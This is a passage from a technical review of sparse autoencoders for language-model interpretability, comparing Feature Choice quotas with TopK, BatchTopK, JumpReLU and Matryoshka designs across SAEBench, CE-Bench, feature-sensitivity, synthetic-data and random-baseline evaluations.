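The test suggested earlier for dead features was to fine-tune one copy of an autoencoder with quotas and one without. If both copies came from the same Mutual Choice autoencoder, the test would also isolate the effect of quotas on reconstruction. A full comparison would also include a TopK autoencoder with the same total training.

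Ayonrinde does not claim that quotas improve on Mutual Choice, and a summary table rates both as "Best" for performance. Since quotas can't raise the total score that the mask keeps, any improvement in reconstruction would probably have to come from better features. Ayonrinde suggests that quotas could improve features by giving every feature some training at each step, but there has been no independent test. Karvonen and colleagues, who include Ayonrinde, mention Feature Choice among recent designs, but it is not one of the seven they trained.

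### Why equal quotas lose quality

Zipf quotas beat equal ones by more than 10% in loss recovered, which is the clearest result about quotas. This difference is large because, with the invented losses used earlier, a fall from 95% to 85% would triple the increase in cross-entropy, from 0.35 to 1.05.

The reason is the same as for TopK, except that the quotas apply to features instead of tokens. Equal quotas give each feature its own cutoff and prevent activations from being reallocated to the features where they would reduce the error most. In the small example, keeping feature A's discarded 6 on token 2 instead of feature F's 0.7 on token 3 would reduce the squared error by 35.5, under the same assumptions as before.

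If the fitted Zipf curve describes how many tokens each feature is relevant to, giving all 24,576 features the same quota would make the quota too small for roughly the 3,000 most common features and too large for the rest. Only about 38% of the activations would go to tokens where the feature is relevant. With 3,072 features the share would be about 46%, so equal quotas fit wider dictionaries less well. These shares depend on the shape of the curve, not on how many features are active per token.

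Splitting common features into narrower ones, as described earlier, would limit the damage, but it uses up features and takes time to learn.

The order of training may therefore have exaggerated the advantage of Zipf quotas. Mutual Choice had already produced features with very uneven frequencies, which Zipf quotas roughly preserve. Equal quotas would have required most features to change how often they fire, with at most 15 million tokens to adapt. Ayonrinde sees the gap as further evidence that naturally occurring features are not equally common. That is plausible, but training an autoencoder with equal quotas from the start would test it better.

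## Interpretability scores on language models

Ayonrinde's description of the experiments includes an automated interpretability evaluation, but the paper gives no score in its text or tables. No later work appears to test Feature Choice on any of the measures below, although papers such as *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) still list it among the available designs. Any conclusions about quotas and interpretability therefore have to come from related designs.

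Most of that evidence comes from SAEBench, the benchmark for which Karvonen and colleagues trained their 200 autoencoders. One of its eight measures is loss recovered. Another tests whether suppressing certain features makes a language model worse at answering questions about dangerous biology but not about other subjects. Gemma 2 2B answered well enough to be tested on only one of the available question sets. The other six measure how well features match concepts that people recognise.

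### Describing a feature in words

Automated interpretability takes a feature and a sample of text, and returns the accuracy of a language model's guesses about where the feature fires. SAEBench uses 2 million tokens of text, cut into sequences of 128 tokens, and proceeds in three steps:

1. It collects the sequences on which the feature fires most strongly, and samples others with a probability proportional to the activation.
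2. GPT-4o mini sees these sequences with the active tokens marked and writes a description of the feature.
3. Using only the description, GPT-4o mini judges which of 14 other sequences activate the feature. Two are among the strongest, two come from the weighted sampling and ten are random.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the score as

$$\text{score}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf 1[\hat y_m=y_m]$$

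where $y_m$ is 1 if the feature fires in sequence $m$ and 0 otherwise, $\hat y_m$ is the guess, and $M$ is the number of sequences. If the feature fires in none of the ten random sequences, a judge that always answers "no" scores 10/14, or 0.71. A single mistake gives 0.93. The useful part of the scale is therefore narrow. An autoencoder's score is the average over 1,000 of its live features.

Interpretability scores rarely distinguish one design from another. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), a paper on autoencoders that score features by cosine similarity, compared several designs with similar numbers of live features. In samples of 1,000 features from each design, the interpretability rates differed by at most 2.1 percentage points, which chance alone could produce. A smaller sample had suggested that one design was better for rare features, but the difference disappeared in the larger sample.

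The number of active features has a clearer effect. In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025), both TopK and BatchTopK features tended to be less interpretable at $k = 128$ than at $k = 32$. Karvonen and colleagues also found that fewer active features often help.

When Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced JumpReLU, they had people rate features alongside an automated study. They concluded that JumpReLU improved reconstruction without making features less interpretable. This is a weaker claim than saying interpretability improved, and it fits the small differences in the automated scores.

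### Finding a known concept

Sparse probing uses texts that researchers have labelled as having or lacking a concept, such as positive sentiment or a programming language. For each text, SAEBench averages each feature's activation over the tokens. It then picks the feature whose average differs most between the two groups, trains a simple classifier on that feature, and reports the classifier's accuracy on new texts. The benchmark has 35 tasks, each with 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, and repeats each task with the top two and top five features.

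High accuracy means that one feature tracks the concept across whole texts. The feature may still fail to fire on some relevant tokens, often because of feature absorption.

Absorption occurs when one concept implies another. Every pig is a mammal, so an autoencoder with a "pig" feature and a "mammal" feature would need both to fire on "pig". It can use one fewer active feature by building the mammal direction into the pig feature and letting the mammal feature fire on all mammals except pigs. The reconstruction is just as good, but a researcher who relies on the mammal feature will miss the pigs.

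SAEBench tests for this with first letters, because the correct answer is known for every word. A feature for "starts with S" might fire on 95% of such tokens and miss an arbitrary 5%. The benchmark first trains a classifier on the language model's own activations, which gives a direction for each letter. It then finds the main feature or features for the letter and measures how much they contribute along that direction. If they fall short on a token and other features make up for it, the absorption score for the token is

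$$\frac{a_{\text{other}}}{a_{\text{other}}+a_{\text{main}}}$$

where each $a$ is a total contribution along the letter's direction. If the main feature contributes 1 on the word "snake" and other features contribute 3, the score is 0.75. The benchmark averages this over all tokens that the classifier gets right and reports 1 minus the average, so higher is better.

### Changing or removing a concept

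RAVEL tests whether a researcher can change one fact about an entity in a language model without changing others. Given two entities, such as Paris and Tokyo, and an attribute to change, such as the country, a training procedure selects which features to copy from Tokyo to Paris. The model then continues prompts about Paris with the altered activations. Ideally, it places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French. The score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same. A reference method that also learns its own directions reached 0.87.

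Spurious correlation removal (SCR) is the test with professions and gender that Brzozowski and Chung used for aligned training. In one version, the classifier learns only from male professors and female nurses, and SAEBench then sets the 20 features most relevant to gender to zero. The score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that this achieves:

$$S_{\text{SCR}}=\frac{A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{best}}-A_{\text{before}}}$$

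Here $A_{\text{best}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If accuracy rises from 60% to 81% and $A_{\text{best}}$ is 95%, the score is 0.6.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends this to several classes. It trains one classifier per class, for example for dentists, architects and attorneys, removes the features most relevant to one class at a time, and records how far each classifier's accuracy falls. The score is the average fall for the targeted class minus the average fall for the others. A fall of 30 points for dentists and 2 points for the rest gives 0.28. (The formula in the SAEBench paper has the opposite sign, so a good result would come out negative, although the paper treats high scores as good.)

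### What SAEBench found for each design

Karvonen and colleagues show most scores of individual designs only in graphs. The table gives the results they state in the text for dictionaries of about 65,000 features on Gemma 2 2B.

| Measure | Best design at an L0 of 40–200 | ReLU design | Effect of more active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | none named | no result stated | often worse |
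| Sparse probing (one feature) | Matryoshka BatchTopK | best overall at an L0 above 200 | best at a moderate number |
| Absorption | Matryoshka BatchTopK | worst | better |
| RAVEL | Matryoshka BatchTopK | worst | better |
| SCR | Matryoshka BatchTopK | worst | best at a moderate number |
| TPP | Matryoshka BatchTopK | worst | better |

TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU all fall between Matryoshka BatchTopK and ReLU on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, but the text includes no ranking of the three. Matryoshka BatchTopK leads by 30–40% on absorption and SCR. On sparse probing, all designs scored within a narrow range, well above the 0.65 accuracy of a classifier that uses a single entry of the activation vector.

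BatchTopK's better reconstruction therefore doesn't give it a clear advantage on these tests. Other pairs of designs reverse rank between reconstruction and these tests. For example, Gated autoencoders recover more loss than p-anneal ones (a ReLU design whose sparsity penalty changes during training), but p-anneal autoencoders do better on absorption.

### Why nested dictionaries lead while reconstructing worse

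Matryoshka BatchTopK selects activations the same way as BatchTopK, but its nested loss also includes the reconstruction error from using only the first groups of features.

This penalizes absorption. Suppose the activation vector for "pig" is the sum of a mammal direction and a pig direction, which are perpendicular and each have length 1. Suppose the mammal feature is in the first group and the pig feature is only in the second.

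| What fires on "pig" | Error with the first group | Error with both groups | Activations used |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pig feature that includes the mammal direction | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Separate mammal and pig features | 1 | 0 | 2 |

An ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder counts only the error with both groups, which is zero either way, so it does better by using one fewer activation. The nested loss adds the errors of both groups, and the separate features do better by 1 to 2. The general feature has to keep firing on the special cases because the first group doesn't include the specialised features.

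The same example shows why reconstruction is worse. The nested design uses two activations where one would be enough, so at a fixed L0 it has fewer left for everything else. Its first features must also contribute to several reconstructions, so training can't optimise them for the full dictionary alone.

Karvonen and colleagues found that as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, automated interpretability and loss recovered generally improved in every design, but absorption worsened and SCR fell in most. They similarly suspect that wider dictionaries split general features into narrower ones, and that the nested loss prevents this by training features at several levels of generality together. SCR still fell with dictionary size when they removed more than 20 features, which suggests that the decline did not occur only because 20 features are a smaller share of a larger dictionary.

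Quotas would change the incentive for absorption in another way. Under TopK or BatchTopK, a mammal feature that doesn't fire on "pig" frees an activation for another feature. Under feature choice, activations can't move between features, so the freed activation can only be used for the mammal feature on a different token. If the quota covers every mammal in the batch, absorption has no benefit. If there are 20 mammals and the quota is 8, other features have to represent the remaining 12, and the benchmark would count this as absorption.

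Equal quotas should therefore do badly on this test for common concepts. Zipf quotas might do better, but Ayonrinde's training order limits the benefit. Training starts with Mutual Choice, so narrower features may already have replaced some broader features on special cases, and quotas that follow the existing frequencies would not let the broader features recover those cases. These are untested predictions from the rule. Ayonrinde reports, again without a score, that two auxiliary losses used in the largest runs seemed to reduce unwanted splitting of features.

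### Small candidate pools in Sampled-SAE

Sampled-SAE, in which only a pool of features can compete in each batch, is the closest design to feature choice that researchers have tested on these measures. Oozeer and colleagues trained it on layer 6 of Pythia-160M and compared it with BatchTopK. The best results came from the L2 rules, with pools three to five times as large as the number of active features per token:

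- Sparse probing with five features was more accurate than with BatchTopK.
- There was substantially less absorption.
- Automated interpretability was about the same.
- Reconstruction error was higher.

BatchTopK was best for automated interpretability and reconstruction combined, while small pools were better for probing and absorption combined. The entropy rule did worse than BatchTopK at probing.

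Oozeer and colleagues credit the gains to a weaker activation lottery. The design of the tests suggests two more specific reasons. First, sparse probing averages activations over a whole text, which favours features that fire on many of its tokens, and small pools consist of such features. Second, small pools exclude many specialised features from each batch, so general features have to cover the tokens those features would have covered, much as in the first group of a nested dictionary. Randomly chosen pools also improved concept detection in some settings, so part of the gain may come from limiting competition, regardless of which features remain.

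The experiment used only 25 million training tokens, a twentieth of the number in SAEBench and probably too few for the scores to settle. The choice of language model is also a problem. Karvonen and colleagues found that the tests with labelled concepts gave substantially different patterns on Pythia-160M than on Gemma 2 2B. For example, the nested design's lead on SCR disappeared on Pythia-160M. They attribute the difference to the fact that the smaller model captures the concepts less well. Both of Sampled-SAE's gains are on tests with labelled concepts.

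Even if the gains persist on larger models, they don't support quotas, because Sampled-SAE and quotas treat rare features in opposite ways. If anything, the result suggests that these tests give higher scores to broad features.

### CE-Bench

Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, score autoencoders without a language model as judge. Their input is 5,000 pairs of short stories, in which the two stories describe a subject and its opposite, such as a powerful computer and a useless device. For each pair, they average every feature's activation over each story, which gives two lists of numbers, $V_1$ and $V_2$. The final score combines three quantities:

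$$\max|V_1-V_2|\;+\;\max|V_1+V_2-I_{\text{avg}}|\;-\;0.25\,S$$

The first is the largest difference in any one feature between the two stories. The second is the largest difference between any feature and its average over all pairs, $I_{\text{avg}}$. The third is a penalty that lowers the score of autoencoders with many active features. Gulko and colleagues rescale the first two before taking the maximum.

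Gulko and colleagues compared the interpretability of six designs with 65,000 features on Gemma 2 2B. TopK and p-anneal scored higher than BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated and ReLU, which agreed closely with SAEBench's automated interpretability scores. BatchTopK scored lower than TopK even though it reconstructs better. They left out Matryoshka BatchTopK because they had no SAEBench interpretability scores for it.

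Across 48 autoencoders, the benchmark put 77% of pairs in the same order as SAEBench. The rank correlation was 0.71, or 0.55 without the sparsity penalty. Gulko and colleagues chose the size of the penalty to maximise the agreement on these same autoencoders, and both benchmarks tend to give lower scores when more features are active. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect sparsity rather than anything about individual features.

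Taking the maximum also means that, for each story pair, the first two terms depend on at most two of the 65,000 features. An autoencoder could therefore score well even if most of its features were dead or meaningless.

### Feature sensitivity

Most of these measures give little information about whether a feature fires on everything it should. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) test this directly in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They give GPT-4.1 mini 15 short texts that activate a feature and ask for ten new ones of the same kind. Sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which the feature fires. GPT-4.1 mini is not given a description of the feature, so a bad description can't lower the score.

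A low score could also mean that the generated texts didn't resemble the feature's real examples. To test this, Tian and colleagues mixed 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their feature with genuine examples and unrelated texts, and had people rate them without knowing which was which. The raters found 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of the genuine ones.

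Sensitivity was nearly unrelated to firing frequency, with a correlation of −0.06 among 2,061 features from a JumpReLU autoencoder that has about a million. Its correlation with automated interpretability was 0.24, so the two scores often differ. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on automated interpretability, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

A feature can miss many of a concept's occurrences and still look interpretable. Suppose a concept appears on one token in 2,000 and the feature fires on an arbitrary half of those occurrences, which gives it a sensitivity of about 50%. In the automated test, the four activating sequences cause no mistakes, and a random sequence of 128 tokens has only about a 3% chance of containing an occurrence that the feature misses. The ten random sequences therefore add about 0.3 mistakes on average, which lowers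 accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

A quota that is too small produces this kind of feature, which fires on the clearest examples and misses the rest. Such a feature may score well on automated interpretability and badly on sensitivity. The near-zero correlation with frequency is consistent with this, because it was measured across different features at the frequencies they reached in training. It doesn't show what happens when a quota limits a feature to only some of its relevant tokens.

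Sensitivity also fell as dictionary size grew. JumpReLU autoencoders with 65,000 features averaged 0.92–0.94, and those with a million averaged 0.85–0.87. At a given size, autoencoders with more features active had higher sensitivity, the opposite of the usual pattern for automated interpretability. Both trends remained after Tian and colleagues adjusted for firing frequency.

They also tested the seven SAEBench designs, but found the results too noisy for strong claims about which was more sensitive. Their appendix lists these averages for the 65,000-feature dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B, before and after removing features that often stopped firing when the researchers shortened their example texts:

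| Design | Features removed | Listed sensitivity before | Listed sensitivity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 41.0% | 0.820 | 0.979 |
| BatchTopK | 42.1% | 0.814 | 0.980 |
| JumpReLU | 39.2% | 0.834 | 0.979 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 49.7% | 0.776 | 0.979 |
| ReLU | 35.0% | 0.848 | 0.983 |

The last two columns are probably mislabelled. According to the main text, ReLU had the lowest sensitivity on this model, but in the table it has the highest of the five. The numbers look more like the share of shortened examples that still activated the feature. The researchers kept only features for which this share was at least 90%, so an average near 0.98 would be expected. Whichever measure the columns show, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU are practically tied.

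### Do the scores reward keeping features alive?

Feature choice is meant to keep every feature in use, but most of these scores would not reflect that benefit. SAEBench draws its 1,000 features for automated interpretability from the live ones, so an autoencoder's score doesn't fall even if half its features are dead. Reviving those features could lower the score if they were harder to interpret than the rest.

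Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 features, but only 5,000 are alive, and 4,000 of those (80%) are interpretable. Suppose quotas then revive the other 5,000 without changing the first group, and 2,000 of the revived features (40%) are interpretable. The dictionary now has 6,000 interpretable features, but the share of live features that are interpretable has dropped from 80% to 60%.

In *Size Doesn't Matter*, cosine scoring kept more features alive than the standard design when no auxiliary loss was used. About the same proportion of live features were interpretable in both, so the cosine autoencoders had more interpretable features in total.

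Dead features also don't affect sparse probing, SCR and TPP, which use only the few features most relevant to a concept. More live features provide more candidates, which could help. But they also give the autoencoder more room to split concepts, and wider dictionaries did worse on most of these tests. A design that keeps every feature alive effectively has a wider dictionary than one of the same nominal size with many dead features, so it might also score worse.

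Interpretability scores can also leave out rare features. Tian and colleagues test only features with at least 15 activating texts in 2 million tokens, or about one token in 133,000. If the features in Ayonrinde's GPT-2 dictionaries followed the fitted Zipf curve, all of them would pass this filter, because even the rarest of 24,576 features would fire about 320 times. In a dictionary of 16 million features with 32 active per token, however, the same curve implies that only about 290,000 features, or fewer than 2%, would fire often enough, and nearly three-quarters would fire less than once on average in the sample. The scores would then describe only the common features, although the claim of no dead features matters most for the rare ones.

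Counting interpretable features instead of averaging their scores would give credit for live features, but the count needs a threshold. Summing the accuracies would not work, because a feature that fires on unrelated tokens can still score about 0.71 if the judge always answers "no". A fairer test of quotas would report how many features pass both automated interpretability and sensitivity tests, on a text sample long enough to include the rarest features. For the dictionary of 16 million, collecting 15 examples of the rarest feature would take about 110 million tokens.

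## Whether the learned features match the true ones

Nobody has a list of the features a language model uses, so benchmarks on language models can't compare learned features with true ones. Artificial data allows this comparison. Researchers choose a set of directions, decide how often each is active, and add the active ones to produce a vector that takes the place of a token. After training an autoencoder on many such vectors, they can measure how closely its features match the chosen directions and whether those features fire on the right samples.

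Artificial data follows the researchers' assumptions, usually that every feature is a single direction and that features add up. A design that fails under these favourable conditions is unlikely to do better on a language model, but one that succeeds may still fail there.

### When too few features are active

*Sparse but Wrong* used such data to study the effect of setting the wrong L0, the average number of active features. Its smallest experiment had five true features at right angles to each other, each active on 40% of samples, so the true L0 was 2. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. With an L0 of 1.8, the learned versions of the other four each included some of the first feature's direction, even though training started from the correct solution. If the first feature instead tended to be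 absent when the others were present, they included a negative amount of its direction.

This mixing lowers the reconstruction error. Consider two true features, F and G, which each have an activation of 1 whenever they are present. Because the budget is too small, the learned version of F is inactive on some samples that contain F. Suppose that, among all the samples where it is inactive, F is present in 60% of those with G and 10% of those without G. The squared error is then smallest if the bias adds 0.1 of F to every reconstruction and the learned direction for G includes another 0.5. If F were never present alongside G, the learned direction for G would include −0.1 of F to cancel the bias.

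A larger experiment had 50 true features and a true L0 of 11 (although the listed firing probabilities add up to about 9.9). At an L0 of 5, every learned feature was a mixture of true features. At an L0 of 18, some were mixtures but many were still correct. The autoencoder trained at an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while one with the correct directions had 4.88 at the same L0. Comparing reconstruction at equal sparsity would therefore favour the wrong dictionary. Some of BatchTopK's advantage over TopK on language models could come from such mixing, which reconstruction error alone can't rule out.

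The starting L0 also mattered. An autoencoder that started training at an L0 of 20 and ended at 11 learned the correct features, while one that started at 2 and ended at 11 kept many wrong ones.

To find the right L0 without knowing the true features, the researchers measure how similar the learned directions are to each other:

$$c_{\text{dec}}=\frac{2}{F(F-1)}\sum_{i<j}\lvert\cos(d_i,d_j)\rvert$$

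where $F$ is the number of learned features and $d_i$ the direction of feature $i$. Features that contain parts of the same true features point in more similar directions, so mixing raises this average. In the artificial data, it was lowest at the true L0 for both BatchTopK and JumpReLU. JumpReLU also tended to settle near the true L0 over a wide range of penalty coefficients.

On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the average rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, the value at which sparse probing worked best. Many published autoencoders have an L0 below 100, so the researchers conclude that most are too sparse. The measure is more useful for ruling out bad values of L0 than for finding the best one, because the curve can be nearly flat over a wide range.

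### A quota that is too small or too large

Feature choice needs a suitable firing frequency for each feature as well as a suitable average. Nobody appears to have tested on artificial data how a wrong quota affects a feature, so what follows is inference.

Suppose the true feature F is present on 100 of 1,000 tokens with an activation of about 1, and the learned feature initially ranks all 100 above the rest. Precision is the share of the learned feature's firings that occur on tokens where F is present, and recall is the share of F's tokens on which the learned feature fires. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high.

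| Quota | Correct firings | False firings | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 100% | 0.67 |

With a quota of 50, the reconstruction omits F on 50 tokens. If another learned feature has spare quota, it can represent F on those tokens, which splits F in two. Otherwise, features that occur together with F can absorb part of it. For example, if G fires on 60 of the 950 tokens where the learned F is silent, and 30 of those contain F, then including about 0.48 of F in G's direction lowers the squared error from about 47 to 35. G then also adds some of F to the reconstruction of the other 30 tokens, which don't contain it.

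With a quota of 200, the effect depends on the feature's scores on the other 900 tokens. If those scores are all negative and the rule allows a feature to use less than its quota, the feature fires only on the right 100 tokens. If 100 of those scores are 0.2 because of overlap with other features, the feature fires on those tokens too. Half of its firings are then wrong, but the false firings add only about 4 to the squared error.

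The learned feature can also mix F with another true feature. Suppose the extra 100 tokens all contain a true feature H that is orthogonal to F, equally strong, and not represented by any other learned feature. If the learned direction lies between F and H, at an angle $\theta$ to F, the squared error is $\sin^2\theta$ on each F token and $\cos^2\theta$ on each H token. The total is 100 for every $\theta$, so minimizing reconstruction error does not favor representing F alone.

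A correct average L0 doesn't prevent any of this, since some quotas can be too small while others are too large. *Sparse but Wrong* reports what may be a similar effect with BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B. At an L0 of 750, some features seemed to become purer and others more mixed, which the paper attributes to the single threshold. Quotas could correct or cause this problem, depending on how well they are chosen.

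The training-order result suggests starting with generous quotas and then lowering them, as Makhzani and Frey did with $k$ to prevent dead features. Finding the right quotas would still be difficult. A designer could train several autoencoders with different Zipf exponents and compare $c_{\text{dec}}$, but couldn't test thousands of quotas separately.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proposes a method similar to quotas and presents it as a provable way to recover features. The method adjusts each feature's bias until the feature fires at a target frequency. Different groups of features have different targets because true features vary in how often they occur. With targets of 5%, 10% and 20%, for instance, the middle group could learn a true feature present on 10% of tokens. The designer would then need to know only the range of frequencies, not the frequency of each feature.

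### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger and more realistic test, *SynthSAEBench*. Its standard data has 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active per sample. Firing frequencies follow a Zipf curve from 40% down to 0.05%. Some features can fire only when a more general one does, as "dog" would only with "animal", and others are correlated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training autoencoders with only 4,096 features, because a language model probably also has more true features than any autoencoder can learn.

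To measure how well the directions match, they pair each learned feature with a different true feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average over the pairs:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{1}{4096}\sum_{(i,j)}\lvert\cos(d_j,f_i)\rvert$$

where $d_j$ is a learned direction and $f_i$ the true direction paired with it. They also calculate the F1 score of each learned feature as a detector of the true feature it most resembles.

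They tested five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds each:

- Matryoshka BatchTopK had the highest MCC and F1, with a peak F1 of about 0.88, although it reconstructed the data poorly.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU had almost identical F1 scores at L0 values of 20 and 25, and were close on MCC and reconstruction.
- Matching pursuit, which selects features one at a time, had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1.
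- The standard L1 design was the fifth.

Simple classifiers trained with the correct answers reached an average F1 of 0.974. The data therefore contained the information needed to detect the features, but no autoencoder fully recovered it. Raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision, the same trade-off as in the quota example.

Orthogonal matching pursuit did better than keeping the highest scores in the earlier example with overlapping features, but the dictionary there was already correct. While the dictionary is still being learned, better selection can help an autoencoder reconstruct the data with the wrong features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between true features, matching pursuit, which is closely related to orthogonal matching pursuit, reconstructed the data even better, but its features became less accurate.

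The benchmark did not include TopK or Feature Choice, and it cites Ayonrinde only to support the Zipf curve. Its standard scores would also do little to show whether quotas protect rare features. An autoencoder with 4,096 perfect features gets an MCC of 1 whichever true features it has learned, so missing the rest does not lower its score. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), which trained 35 autoencoders on the same data, assumes that they learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent features. A test of quotas would have to report recovery separately for rare and common features. Even the rarest feature in the benchmark fires on one sample in 2,000, whereas Bricken and colleagues found interpretable features that fire on around one token in 100,000.

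### Good reconstruction from a few frequent features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a wider range of frequencies. Their data has 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active per sample, and the features fire independently. Every feature is equally common in one version of the data, while frequencies in the other range from about one sample in 16 to one in 316,000. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct L0.

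| Design | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

When the true features occurred with unequal frequencies, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, mainly by learning the most frequent features. The frequency distribution implies that the most common 9% of features produce about 59% of all activations, and the most common 43% produce almost 99%. An autoencoder can therefore miss more than half of the true features with little effect on the reconstruction.

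This partly supports using quotas, because minimizing reconstruction error alone does little to make an autoencoder learn rare features. But a positive quota also makes very rare features fire on unrelated tokens, as described earlier, and that problem would be severe here. In a batch of 1,536 samples, 54% of the true features would appear less than once on average. With a quota of 1, about 205 of every 206 firings of the rarest feature would be false, unless its scores on the samples without it were negative.

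Rarity doesn't explain the results with equal frequencies either, because three designs failed even though no feature was rarer than any other. Equal quotas would have matched the true frequencies on average, but it is unknown whether they would have led to the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK succeeded because its strict limit on each token leaves less room for alternative solutions. Feature choice, which they did not test, has a strict limit on each feature but not on each token, so this explanation doesn't predict whether it would succeed.

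TopK's lead is surprising, because the number of active features per sample varied with a standard deviation of about 4.5, which should favour BatchTopK. Korznikov and colleagues found the same lead when they trained their four designs on SynthSAEBench data. The table shows the average similarity between true features and their closest learned counterparts:

| Design | $k = 20$ | $k = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
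| TopK | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.38 |

Matryoshka came last in this test but first in the one by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. The two groups used different measures and settings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned JumpReLU for artificial data and gave Matryoshka a special auxiliary loss, whereas Korznikov and colleagues reused the settings from their own artificial data. Tuning may therefore matter as much as the selection rule. Every design did better with $k = 100$ than with $k = 20$, even though the true L0 is 34. This fits the finding that an L0 that is too low does more damage than one that is too high.

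### Random baselines on real activations

Korznikov and colleagues also looked for a way to test autoencoders on real activations, where the true features are unknown. They trained autoencoders with part of the network held at or near random values. If the usual scores reflect how well an autoencoder has learned the model's features, these versions should do much worse. The table shows results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features and an L0 of 160:

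| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing (one feature) | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder directions stay close to random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder weights fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The version with decoder directions close to random also scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for full training. With random encoder weights, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

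Across two models, three layers and two designs, fully trained autoencoders did significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. Korznikov and colleagues therefore somewhat overstate their results when they say the baselines match fully trained autoencoders.

The most successful baseline is also only partly random. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, but each can still reach a similarity of up to 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its starting point. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The encoder can learn freely, so the autoencoder still has considerable room to learn what each feature responds to.

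Even so, the differences are so small that improvements in these scores are weak evidence that a new rule finds better features. Researchers testing Feature Choice on the same benchmarks would need to train the random versions with the same quotas and check that the fully trained version was clearly better.

The random versions of TopK also scored nearly as well as the fully trained one on real activations. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage on artificial data doesn't carry over. But if the scores can't distinguish true features from partly random ones, TopK may still have that advantage.

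### Agreement between training runs

Another test that doesn't require knowing the true features is to train an autoencoder twice with different random seeds and compare the results. Features that appear in only one run may be accidents of training. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that agreement between runs should be a standard measure of quality. They calculate it like the MCC, but pair the features of one run with those of another.

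There is a theoretical reason to expect high agreement from TopK. If every token has exactly $k$ active features, the reconstruction is perfect, and no two combinations of $k$ features produce the same vector, then sufficiently varied data determines the dictionary up to the order and scale of its features. Real autoencoders don't reconstruct perfectly, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. In a small artificial test with 16 true features and three active per sample, TopK's match with the true features was 0.97, compared with 0.63 for the standard design.

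On Pythia-160M, TopK and BatchTopK runs agreed most among seven designs, with an average agreement of 0.80 for TopK. However, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that on GPT-2, TopK runs agreed with each other less than runs of ReLU and Gated autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty did. On Llama 3 8B, two TopK runs with 131,000 features each shared only 30% of their features.

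The conflict may come from how the two groups measured agreement. Song and colleagues averaged the similarity over all features and chose each design's settings to maximise it. Their standard autoencoders had many features that almost never fired, which lowered the average. The other study counted a feature as shared only if the encoder and decoder both paired it with the same counterpart at a similarity of at least 0.7. The groups also used different language models and dictionary sizes, so it is unclear which design is more stable.

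Learned features can match the true ones closely even when separate training runs agree less with each other. When Song and colleagues trained a TopK autoencoder with 160 features on data with 80 true features, its match with the true features was 0.95, but agreement between runs was only 0.77. Several learned features could represent the same true feature, and different runs ended up with different sets.

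Rare features agree less. In the TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M, features that fired on fewer than about 2.4 tokens per million had an average similarity of 0.51 between runs, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent group. Song and colleagues explain this with an experiment on Zipf-distributed features. They created ten groups of 80 true features and drew each sample from a single group, with group $i$ chosen with probability $p_i$ proportional to $1/i$. A TopK autoencoder with only 80 features divided them approximately according to

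$$D_i = 80\,\frac{p_i^{1.4}}{\sum_j p_j^{1.4}}$$

where $D_i$ is the number of learned features devoted to group $i$. By this formula, the most common group gets about 38 learned features and the rarest 1.5. Dividing them in proportion to frequency would give 27 and 2.7.

Equal quotas should produce roughly the proportional division, though no one has tested this. With eight of the 80 learned features active per sample, each would have to fire on 10% of samples. The most common group makes up 34% of samples, so if each feature fired on only one group's samples and every sample still had eight active features, 27 features would go to that group. The rarest group would gain about one feature, but would still have fewer than three for its 80 true features.

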